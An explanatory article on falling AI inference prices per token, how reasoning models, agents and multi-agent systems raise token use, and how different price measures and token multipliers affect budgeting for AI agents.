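# Falling inference prices and the cost of running many AI agents

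## Tokens, prices and agents: the background

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text. Running a trained model is called "inference", and companies that sell it charge by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. Since 2021, the price per token for a given level of model ability has fallen very fast. Over the same period, developers have built systems that work through a problem at length before answering, or that run many copies of a model on one task. These systems use far more tokens than a simple question and answer. Whether a completed task now costs less, and whether a firm can afford to run many AI agents at once, depends on whether the price per token has fallen by a larger factor than token use has grown.

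### How providers bill for tokens

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, each of which can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the usual rule of thumb for English, that a token is about four characters and 100 tokens are about 75 words. These ratios differ in other languages. Two models can also split the same English sentence into different numbers of tokens, so different sellers' prices per token are not always exactly comparable.

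Providers charge separate rates for different kinds of token. Input tokens are what the customer sends, including the question, instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. Output tokens are what the model generates. Cached input is text the provider has kept after processing it for a recent request, so the model doesn't have to process it again. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model in December 2026, at $8 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million cached input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An output token therefore costs as much as five fresh input tokens or a hundred cached ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same input and output rates for the rival model of that name, but $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. The bill is the number of tokens of each kind times its rate, added together.

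Anthropic's *Pricing* includes a worked bill for a one-hour programming session with Claude Opus 5, an older model that costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The session uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, which cost $0.625, plus $0.08 for the hour of running time. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the token cost falls to $0.445. The average price across all 65,000 tokens then falls from about $9.60 to about $6.85 per million, although the listed rates stay the same. The example leaves out the fee for storing text in the cache, which would reduce the saving. In the arithmetic below, "price per token" means this effective average price. It also depends on speed, since Anthropic halves its rates for jobs that can wait and doubles them for faster output.

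### Reasoning models, agents and multi-agent systems

Before it answers, a reasoning model generates tokens to work through the problem, breaking it into parts and trying an approach that it may drop for another. OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning models in September 2024. Customers could not see the reasoning tokens but paid for them as output, as Willison pointed out in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* puts the number at anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands per response, and gives a sample usage record in which reasoning accounts for 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens. The customer in that example pays for more than seven times as many output tokens as the 162 in the answer. Buyers can usually choose how much effort the model spends. OpenAI tells its enterprise customers that more effort doesn't change the price per token but can change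 the number of tokens, and therefore the bill.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It picks an action, such as searching the web or running a program, receives the result as input, and picks the next action, until it judges the job finished. Each step normally resends the history of the job as well, so long jobs use many input tokens. The cached rate therefore matters much more to someone running agents than to someone asking single questions.

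In a multi-agent system, several instances of a model work on one job. The standard example is Anthropic's research tool of June 2025. A lead agent analyses the request, chooses a strategy and launches sub-agents that search in parallel, as The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes. In Anthropic's data, which Willison quotes, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. Anthropic has since reported that in its tests Claude Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds of sub-agents, and even over a thousand.

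### The spend identity

One equation ties these quantities together:

total spend = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

By definition, spending on inference equals the number of tasks times the tokens used per task times the price per token, so a change in one factor is not enough to predict the change in spending. For example, a firm that runs 1,000 tasks a month, each using 20,000 tokens, at an effective price of $10 per million tokens, buys 20 million tokens and spends $200. If the price falls tenfold, the firm spends $20, provided the number of tasks and the tokens per task stay the same.

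| | Tasks | Tokens per task | Price per million | Spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price fall | 1,000 | 20,000 | $10 | $200 |
| Same tasks, with a reasoning model | 1,000 | 60,000 | $1 | $60 |
| Twice the tasks, with an agent | 2,000 | 100,000 | $1 | $200 |
| Three times the tasks, with a multi-agent system | 3,000 | 300,000 | $1 | $900 |

After a tenfold price fall, a firm spends less if it buys fewer than ten times as many tokens as before, and more if it buys over ten times as many. But total spending is a poor guide to whether the work got cheaper. The firm that moved to a single agent has the same bill as before, even though its cost per task fell from twenty cents to ten. With the multi-agent system, a task costs thirty cents, 50% more than before, which the firm may still accept if the work is better.

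In practice, the equation's three factors do not change independently. A lower price gives firms a reason to assign more tasks or let the model work longer on each. A firm that responds by switching to a more expensive model does not get the full price reduction.

### LLMflation, and the bills that followed

In November 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published an essay that gave the fall in prices a name. *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) tracked the cheapest model of a fixed quality in each month since late 2021. It measured quality by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, and averaged input and output prices from old price lists in the Internet Archive. In November 2021 only GPT-3 could score 42 on the test, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, reached the same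 score at $0.06 per million tokens, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 was the first to reach in March 2023, the price had fallen by a factor of about 62, or roughly twelvefold a year.

Appenzeller illustrates the fall in prices with a person who talks for ten hours a day, every day of the year. A model of GPT-3's class could process all of those words for about $2, compared with around $2,000 at GPT-3's original price.

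Appenzeller acknowledged faults in the method. Developers can train a model on the test, which inflates its score, and the search covered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it may have missed cheaper ones. He attributed the fall in prices to several independent causes, including better chips, smaller models trained on more text, competition between companies that host freely available models, and storing a model's numbers in 4 bits each instead of 16. That last reduction can't go much further, and Appenzeller allowed that the decline in prices might slow. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used a larger set of prices and also found remarkably fast falls at fixed benchmark performance. Gundlach and colleagues warn, however, that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from more costly models.

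According to the a16z essay, OpenAI's leading model at the time, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch. Users who wanted the best model therefore still paid the old price per token, and the thousandfold saving went only to those who were content with 2021 quality. Reasoning models like o1 also used more tokens for each answer.

By 2025 and 2026 firms were noticing the effect in their accounts. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token consumption grew by 450 per cent. If both figures describe the same buyers, their bill became 2.75 times as large (5.5 times the tokens at half the price). The article also reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. Torsten Slok, chief economist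 of the investment firm Apollo, called the pattern an instance of the Jevons paradox, and people in the debate still use the term.

The paradox comes from *The Coal Question* (1865), by the economist William Stanley Jevons. Many people in Britain expected better engines and furnaces to make up for the coming scarcity of coal, which Jevons called "wholly a confusion of ideas". He reasoned from a product much like the spend identity, in which the coal an industry burns equals the number of works multiplied by the average tonnage each consumes. If a blast furnace needs less coal for the same yield of iron, profits rise and draw in capital, iron gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and eventually the greater number of furnaces more than offsets the saving in each. By Jevons's figures, the coal needed per ton of iron in Scotland fell to less than a third of its former amount, and total consumption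 then rose tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold. He exempted the coal that households burned in their grates, where he thought savings would not be offset in this way. The book had other concerns, chiefly the exhaustion of the mines, but Missemer (2012) observes that readers now know it mainly for this argument. Whether token use follows the same pattern depends on how strongly buyers respond to a lower price.

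### Three views of what cheap tokens do

Some developers and analysts expect cheap tokens to make many-agent designs ordinary. An early example, *Falling LLM token prices and what they mean for AI companies*, urges developers to design for where the technology is heading and predicts that prices will keep falling rapidly. If a multi-agent system needs fifteen times the tokens of a chat, and the price falls tenfold a year, then after about fourteen months the system costs what the chat used to cost. The extra tokens can also improve results. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites Anthropic's finding that its multi-agent research system beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal test, and attributes many such gains to the use of more tokens.

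The calculation assumes that the buyer stays with a model of fixed quality, but people who run large teams of agents often want the newest one. It also assumes that today's prices are sustainable. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*, from March 2026, argues that investors are subsidising customers much as they once subsidised taxi rides, and that AI companies will have to charge more once they answer to public shareholders. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both priced the newest versions of their top models a fifth below the previous versions.

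Slok and the Bain analysts argue that growing token use uses up the savings from lower prices. According to the analysts, companies upgrade to the newest model instead of keeping the old one and saving the difference, more capable agents use more tokens on each query, and teams that have seen an agent manage a hard job give it a harder one. Anyone setting a budget should take this seriously, because somebody in the firm has good reason to make each of these choices. The argument is weaker as a verdict on cost, because the size of a bill doesn't show how much work the firm got for it. A bill 2.75 times as large is bad news if the firm got the same work, but excellent news if it got ten times as much.

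A third view is that spending depends on what buyers think the work is worth. Anthropic wrote of its own research system, in a passage Willison quotes, that multi-agent systems make economic sense only for tasks valuable enough to justify the cost of the extra tokens. On this view, a fall in prices makes more tasks affordable, but the budget grows only if those tasks are worth doing. Uber's response to its overspending fits this view fairly well: according to Rogelberg, the company capped AI spending at $1,500 a month per employee, a limit that stays the same whatever a token costs. But Uber set the cap after the money was spent, which suggests that it learned what the work was worth to it only by overpaying. Nobody can directly observe what a buyer thinks a task is worth, and if that value is inferred from spending, the theory is consistent with any level of spending.

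## Choosing a price measure

The spend identity includes one price, and any of four figures could be used for it. The list price is the price per million tokens that a provider publishes for a named model. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price on a given date for a set score on a benchmark, a standard test for models. The frontier price is the price of the strongest model on sale. The effective price, used above, is the average over the models and token types that buyers pay for. In 2025 and 2026 these figures moved by very different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions, because each holds something different constant.

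| Measure | What stays constant | Question it answers | Error if used for another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | The named model | What will the same work on the same model cost next month? | Leaves out cheaper new models, so AI seems hardly to get cheaper |
| Fixed-capability price | The test score | What will today's quality cost later? | Sets too low a budget for a firm that keeps upgrading |
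| Frontier price | The place at the top of the market | What does it cost to stay with the best model? | Makes routine work look too expensive |
| Effective price | Nothing | What did buyers pay on average? | A change in the mix of tokens looks like a price cut |

Using the wrong price measure can cause very large budgeting errors. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a year on the newest flagship model. It reads a 2026 estimate that AI of a fixed capability gets 13 times cheaper each year, so it budgets about $7,700 for the next year. If it then upgrades to a flagship that charges twice as much per token, as OpenAI's customers did when they moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the same number of tokens costs $200,000, or 26 times the budget. The estimate may still be right for a firm that only needs last year's quality.

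### What a fixed score costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published estimates in 2025 of how quickly the price of a fixed level of capability falls. Its researchers took six benchmarks and set a threshold at each record score. For each threshold, they kept every model that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model had. They averaged input and output prices, with input weighted three to one. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these prices gives a constant yearly rate of decline.

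One of the thresholds is GPT-4's score of 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. The lowest price for that score fell as follows:

| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33 per cent | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
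| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, but the rate calculated from only the first and last prices is about 27-fold. Most of the fall came between November 2023 and May 2024, when the price dropped more than 100-fold, and it then hardly moved for seven months. A buyer who relied on the fitted rate in May 2024 would have expected another ninefold fall by December.

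Across all the benchmarks and thresholds, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The steepest trends rest on little data. The trend for GPT-4o's score on the same exam, close to 900-fold a year, is based on only four models, all from a seven-month period in 2024. When the researchers dropped data from before January 2024, the median rose to 200-fold. They took this as a sign that the decline had sped up, but they were less sure that the fastest falls would persist.

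Epoch AI left reasoning models out of the study because they generate so many more tokens that comparing prices per token would be misleading. As a check, the researchers recalculated six of the trends in dollars per completed test instead of dollars per token. The two measures mostly agreed. Where they differed most, the cost of the test fell 200-fold a year and the price per token fell 400-fold.

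Gundlach and colleagues, in November 2025, put token use into the measure from the start. For each model they multiplied the tokens it had used on a benchmark by the lowest prices on offer at the time, which gives the cost of running the whole test. They then fitted this equation:

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The logit of a score is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale, so going from 90 to 95 per cent counts for more than going from 50 to 55. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost among models with the same score. For example, a value of about −1.67 means that the cost falls 5.3-fold a year.

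That result is for GPQA Diamond, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.4 to 11.5. For AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the cost fell 11.7-fold a year. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, it fell 4.7-fold, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, which includes a rise in cost. These figures come from models that offered the best score for their price when they appeared. In the full set of models, the falls were smaller, at 3.8-fold, 7-fold and 1.6-fold respectively. The authors summarise their main estimates as a fall of roughly 5 to 10 times a year.

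They offer three reasons why their figure is so far below Epoch AI's figures. First, they count the tokens each model uses, so a reasoning model with a low price per token but heavy token use doesn't look cheaper than it is. Second, their data start in April 2024 and miss the first years of the market. Third, they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark, which makes freak results less likely. The starting date is the weakest explanation, since the earlier study found that prices fell faster after January 2024.

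A single average also hides wide variation. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond score, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the best group but only 1.7-fold in the weakest. A firm that needed last year's best model can therefore expect a much steeper price drop than one that uses a weak, cheap model to sort its mail.

Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2026 with a method that also covers reasoning models. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. After four such quarters, about one thirteenth of the starting cost remains, hence the figure of 13 times a year. The estimate uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. According to Huxiu's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, a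 model with a larger reasoning budget costs more per question and may score higher, so the method gives each model a curve of score against cost. Overlaying the curves of many models shows the lowest cost of each score at each date.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that a version of OpenAI's o3 from January 2025 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. That is around 80-fold a year, far above their average, because the score was still new. When a level of performance first appears, its cost falls 66 per cent a quarter (75-fold a year), but two years later it falls only 32 per cent a quarter (4.7-fold a year). They suggest that sellers can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.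 This pattern fits the spread between score bands that Gundlach and colleagues found. It also means that 13-fold a year is the wrong rate for most plans, because it is too low for the first year of a newly reached ability and too high for an ability that is two years old.

### Why another index shows a far slower fall

Economists have an older method for separating price from quality, which statistical agencies use for computers. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) applied it to 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models. Zhu first estimated a single capability number for each model from thousands of benchmark scores, then regressed the logarithm of price on that number and on the month to estimate how the price of a given capability changed from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40 per cent a year, with an interval from 10 to 59 per cent. Expressed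 as in the other studies, prices fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Lowest price per token for a set score, without reasoning models | November 2021 to February 2025 | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a whole test at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
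| Roodman | Lowest cost for a set score, at any reasoning budget | Since 2023 | 13 times |
| Zhu | Average list price per token at a given capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |
| Zhu | List prices of models already on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 times |

Part of the gap between 13 and 1.7 arises because Zhu's index averages over all the models on sale, while Roodman's buyer always moves to the cheapest one that will do. But even when Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a given capability, the price per token fell no more than about 1.6-fold a year for the middle of the market and 2.3-fold for the upper quarter. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different periods and score levels, and from the number of tokens each answer takes, which a price per token leaves out. Zhu also tried to build a series per completed task, but he had only one token count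 for each model, from the summer of 2026, and the results were consistent with either a rise or a fall. His data cover just 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's estimate, so they do not refute that estimate.

Prices can also seem to fall faster than they did if developers train models on benchmark questions, which raises scores without a matching gain in ability. Zhu found signs of this in six of the ten benchmarks that anchor his capability scale. Removing the six barely changed the ranking of the models, but on one version of the calculation it cut the estimated yearly price fall from about 59 per cent to about 32 per cent, because a price index depends on how far apart the models are on the scale as well as on their order. Every fixed-capability estimate in the table is open to the same problem, and none of the others has a comparable test for it.

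For planning, the assumption that prices fall 13-fold a year suits a buyer whose work resembles exam questions and who will switch models whenever a cheaper one appears. A firm that stays with one provider and pays by the token should assume a much slower fall until someone has tracked token use month by month.

### Frontier and list prices in 2026

The price per token of leading models has fallen much less than the price of a fixed level of quality. Output from a leading model cost $60 per million tokens in 2021 (GPT-3) and $40 in December 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2), a fall of one third in five years. The price of GPT-3's level of quality fell by a factor of 1,000 in three years.

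Prices have not fallen steadily. In the first half of 2026, several flagship models became more expensive. OpenAI charged twice as much per token for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at a higher price than its Opus models, and Google raised the price of its Gemini flagships. The effect of switching to GPT-5.5 on a user's bill also depended on how many tokens each model needed for the job. Prices began to fall in July, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model than its flagship, by 80 per cent. In the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic released new versions of their top models and charged a fifth less for them. The price of a million input tokens fell from $10 to $8, and that of a million output tokens from $50 to $40. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 costs 60 per cent more per token than Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic still sells.

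The average of list prices shows the same pause. In Zhu's index, all of the fall in prices at constant quality came in 2025, with none from January to July 2026. The index ends just as the cuts began, so it cannot show their full extent. The cuts do not seem to have been widespread. Of the 203 models with a price in both July and August 2026, 72 per cent cost the same in both.

The list price of a model usually changes little after launch. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a company changing the price of its own model after launch, and in Zhu's data the prices of models already on sale fell by 7 per cent a year. Cheaper AI nearly always comes as a new model. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered his data. A firm that signs up for a named model and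 waits for it to get cheaper will therefore usually be disappointed, and an analyst who tracks named models will conclude that prices have barely fallen.

A flat frontier price per token also understates what the best models cost to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models through a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models had become larger and reasoned at greater length. Across all the models in their data, the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose, so the demand for bigger models and more reasoning had offset the savings per token. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond depended on this extra spending, since scores rose only about half as fast among models that cost the same to run as they did overall. Spending mattered less on the mathematics and software tests.

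Anyone who must have the best model should therefore plan with the frontier price and not count on falls in the fixed-capability price to lower their costs. If the cost of a new level of performance falls 66 per cent in the first three months, as Roodman and Bye estimate, a firm that can put off a job for that long pays about a third of the price. On the AIME problems, Gundlach and colleagues found that a model costing ten cents to run could match the score of a one-dollar model from about three months earlier. Three months may be far too long for a product that competes on quality, but a firm processing a backlog of old documents could wait and save about two thirds of the bill.

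### Why prices fall, and which falls will last

Appenzeller's list of causes included better chips, smaller models and competition. Developers often make the smaller models by distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one. Prices may also have fallen because serving software makes better use of each chip, for example by handling many customers' requests together, and because investors are paying part of the bill. The cause matters to buyers because better chips and smaller models will remain, while a subsidy can end suddenly.

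Epoch AI did not try to divide the fall among these causes, and found no clear evidence that shrinking margins were behind it. Gundlach and colleagues did, with the help of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since many companies can host the same open model, none of them can charge much more than the cost of the computing. A fall in the price of open models should therefore reflect technical progress. Dividing it by the improvement in chips, which they take to cut costs by 30 per cent a year, leaves the part they attribute to algorithms. Whatever the market as a whole gained beyond the open models is a rough measure of competition. Their published rates give these yearly factors, which multiply to the whole:

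| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms, in a broad sense | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Remainder, including margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Whole fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |

So algorithms account for about 3-fold a year on both tests. "Algorithms" here includes distillation, better training data, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. Because the figure is a remainder, it must also include serving software. The study has no evidence that separates these effects. Mixture-of-experts models offer the best value among open models at moderate and high cost, but they are also newer, and the authors decline to attribute the advantage to the design itself.

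The figure of 3 is also uncertain. Its interval on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8, and it applies only to open models that set a new record for value. Across all the open models in the data, the estimate on that test shows no gain once the effect of better chips is removed. To support the figure, Gundlach and colleagues cite an experimental finding that energy efficiency improved 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025 on constant hardware. If that is the total for two years, the improvement is less than 1.8-fold a year, and the finding supports the figure less than they suggest.

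List prices also give some evidence about margins. A better chip lowers the cost of running old models as well as new ones. If providers passed that saving on, the prices of existing models would fall by about 30 per cent a year, but Zhu measured a fall of 7 per cent. Either providers leave old models on old chips, or they keep most of the saving as margin and compete through new releases. Among models in one middle band of GPQA Diamond scores, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of closed models dropped suddenly while the price of open models did not. The drop therefore looks more like the result of a price war than of a technical advance.

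Subsidy is the hardest cause to measure because the companies' costs are private. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on the article by Roodman and Bye, expected their curve to be much flatter if the AI companies' losses were added to the price. He may be right about the level of prices, but a subsidy could explain the rate of decline only if it grew several-fold every year relative to the price and the companies that host open models matched it. If the whole remainder in the table were subsidy and it vanished, a given GPQA Diamond score would still cost 4.6 times less after a year. The AIME figure would drop more, from 11.7 to 4.7. These calculations assume that hosts of open models cover their costs, which is likely over the long run but not certain for a young company with investors' money to spend. A buyer who worries about a sudden price rise can get quotes for a suitable open model from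 several hosts and use that model as a fallback.

### The composition trap

The effective price looks like the natural choice for anyone with a budget, since it comes from real bills. It takes account of cached input, discounts for large customers and cheap overnight jobs, all of which list prices miss. Ramp, a business-payments company, and Silicon Data, a market-data firm, publish indexes of it. But, as the Claude Opus 5 session showed, this average can fall while the listed rates stay the same. It depends on the share of each kind of token:

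effective price = (share of fresh input × its rate) + (share of cached input × its rate) + (share of output × its rate)

Agents change the shares. For example, an agent billed at GPT-6.2 Astra's rates of $8 for fresh input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output might start with 20,000 tokens of instructions and documents and take 50 steps. At each step it writes 300 tokens and receives 700 from its tools, so the history grows by 1,000 tokens, and the next step sends all of it again. Over the whole job the model reads about 2.2 million tokens, of which 69,000 are new and the other 2.16 million come from the cache.

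The new input costs $0.55, the cached input $0.86 and the output $0.60, for a total of about $2.01, excluding any fee for storing text in the cache. Over 2.24 million tokens, that is an effective price of $0.90 per million. A simple chat with 1,500 tokens of new input and 500 of output costs 3.2 cents, or $16 per million.

Now take a firm whose staff hold 50,000 such chats a month, and let it add 400 agent jobs:

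| | Tokens per month | Bill | Effective price per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats only | 100 million | $1,600 | $16.00 |
| Chats and agent jobs | 996 million | $2,406 | $2.42 |

The effective price has fallen by 85 per cent, although list prices have not changed and no chat has become cheaper. Use has risen tenfold, so the bill has gone up by half. The decision to use agents caused both the fall in the effective price and the rise in use, but an analyst who saw only the totals might well conclude that cheaper tokens had caused the rise in use.

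Cached tokens add more to the cost when a model works in many steps than when it answers single questions. Gundlach and colleagues could ignore them when pricing GPQA Diamond, a set of single questions, because there were about a twentieth as many cached tokens as other kinds and each cost about a tenth as much. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model works through a software problem in many steps, cached tokens made up a significant part of the cost.

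Pricing a fixed basket of tokens avoids this problem. An analyst takes the number of tokens of each kind that a typical job uses and calculates their total cost at the old and new rates. For the firm above, a chat costs 3.2 cents and an agent job $2.01 both before and after, so the price change is zero. The basket has to match the buyer's own work, because a real price cut can leave some buyers' costs unchanged. If the cached rate had been $0.80 and the provider had halved it, the agent job would have become 30 per cent cheaper, but the chat would have cost the same.

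## Estimating tokens per task

To price a basket of tokens, a buyer has to know how many tokens the job takes. If nobody has built the design yet, the usual approach is to count the tokens that the job uses now and multiply by a ratio that someone has measured for a similar change. That ratio is the token multiplier:

forecast tokens = tokens the job uses now × token multiplier

If a chat uses 2,000 tokens and a reasoning model uses five times as many on the same question, the forecast is 10,000 tokens. The multiplier is hard to choose. Published figures for replacing a chat with an agent range from 4 to 1,200, because researchers have compared different tasks and may have counted tokens differently.

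### Reasoning models

The simplest way to measure how reasoning affects token use is to run the same model with reasoning on and off. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports such a test with Qwen-4B, a small open-weight model. The model averaged 1,943 tokens per question without reasoning and 8,728 with it, about 4.5 times as many, and its accuracy rose from 53 to 77 per cent.

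A forecaster who counts only the text of the answer will underestimate token use by much more. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that, across many runs with reasoning switched on, reasoning accounts for a median of 94.7 per cent of spending on generated tokens. Reasoning and answer tokens cost the same, so the model generates about 19 tokens for every token the customer reads. This is consistent with the multiplier of 4.5, because a model without reasoning often puts its working into the answer. That is probably why Qwen-4B still wrote nearly 2,000 tokens.

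The effort setting matters about as much as the choice to use reasoning at all. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) had an agent fix five software bugs with the Kimi K3 model. The highest setting cost 3.6 to 6.5 times as much as the lowest, depending on the bug. A forecast for "a reasoning model" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the effort setting.

In 2025 Epoch AI reported that models' responses to benchmark questions were getting longer. In TWIML AI's *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?* (2026), the Stanford professor Christopher Potts discusses "tokenflation", the possibility that token use is growing faster than the measurable value of the results.

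For a fixed task, however, token use can fall quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini on high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 on low effort needed about 5 million for the same score. The cost fell only about threefold, which implies that each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much. A buyer who accounted for the fall in tokens but assumed the old price per token would have budgeted about a third of the actual cost. Two models are too few to establish a yearly rate.

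One direct reason for the fall, according to Epoch AI, is that developers can train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models can also do more without written reasoning. According to *Estimating no-CoT task completion time horizons*, GPT-5.5 can answer questions this way that take a person about three minutes, with 50 per cent reliability. That time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. But the gain is uneven. One reader of the post pointed out that GPT-5.5 without written reasoning still fails at a countdown in which it must replace the multiples of 7 with another word.

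The hardest tasks need more tokens because they take more steps. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success over many attempts. Epoch AI argues that this makes new tasks possible largely by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs. So the tasks that a new model can do but its predecessor couldn't are often long. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of problems that each require several mental skills, average token use rises roughly exponentially with difficulty, and essentially every model reasons at greater length on harder problems.

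A simple equation can hold both trends:

log(tokens) = a + b × difficulty − c × time

In this formula, b is how steeply token use rises with difficulty, and c is how fast it falls each year for a fixed task. If the hardest task that people attempt becomes harder by s units a year, the logarithm of the tokens it needs changes by b × s − c a year. For example, if models need half as many tokens each year for the same problem, but users move on to problems that would have taken four times as many, token use per problem doubles. This would fit Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the cost of running the leading models through a benchmark has risen. A firm should therefore expect its token count to fall when it moves to a newer model if its job stays the same, but to rise if it always hands over its hardest work.

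### What the market averages measure

Benchmarks consist mostly of hard questions, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. They saw each request's length, model and timing, but not its text.

| Measure | Earlier | Late 2025 |
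|---|---|---|
| Average input per request | About 1,500 tokens (early 2024) | Over 6,000 tokens |
| Average output per request | About 150 tokens (early 2024) | About 400 tokens |
| Share of tokens that went through reasoning models | Negligible (early 2025) | Over 50 per cent |
| Share of tokens for programming | About 11 per cent (early 2025) | Over 50 per cent |

The output figure is only 400 tokens, even with reasoning tokens included. Qwen-4B used more than twenty times as many on an average test question. Many requests are evidently short or easy, so a firm that applied a benchmark's token count to its customer-service chats would badly overestimate the bill.

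Much of the fourfold growth in average input tokens per request came from programmers, who sent longer requests and made up a growing share of the traffic. Programming requests often exceed 20,000 input tokens, while requests in other categories stayed short and fairly flat. As with average prices, a change in the mix of work can move the average, so the fourfold growth doesn't mean that each kind of work came to need four times as much input.

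The data also record requests rather than whole tasks. An agent that takes 50 steps makes 50 requests, so its job appears as 50 separate items. Average request length can stay flat while agents take more steps per job, and the study doesn't link requests from the same job. The sample also leaves out developers who run small models on their own machines, and the categories are based on about 0.25 per cent of requests.

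*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's volume grew from 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, nearly 68-fold in fifteen months. This growth includes new customers and new uses, so it doesn't measure growth in tokens per task. Even if the average request had become four times as long, OpenRouter would still have handled about 17 times as many requests a week.

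### Agents and teams of agents

The token multipliers that Willison quotes from Anthropic's 2025 data, 4 for an agent and 15 for a multi-agent system, are averages over the different requests people made to each kind of system. People ask a chat quick questions, but they give a research system jobs such as finding every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The figure of 15 therefore reflects both the multi-agent design and the larger jobs. It also can't be used as a cost multiplier, because the version Anthropic tested ran its lead agent on Claude Opus 4 and its sub-agents on Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model.

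The gap in token use between chat and agents is far larger for programming. For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents with eight models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, four times each. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single coding question without tools. Most of the extra tokens are input, because agents resend the job's history at each step.

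A task that uses 1,200 times as many tokens can cost far less than 1,200 times as much. The 50-step agent job in the earlier example used 2.24 million tokens, 1,120 times as many as the 2,000-token chat. But nearly all of them were cheap cached tokens, so the job cost $2.01 against 3.2 cents for the chat, or 63 times as much. Multiplying a chat bill by the ratio of total tokens can therefore overestimate an agent's cost almost twentyfold. The forecast needs separate counts of fresh input, cached input and output tokens.

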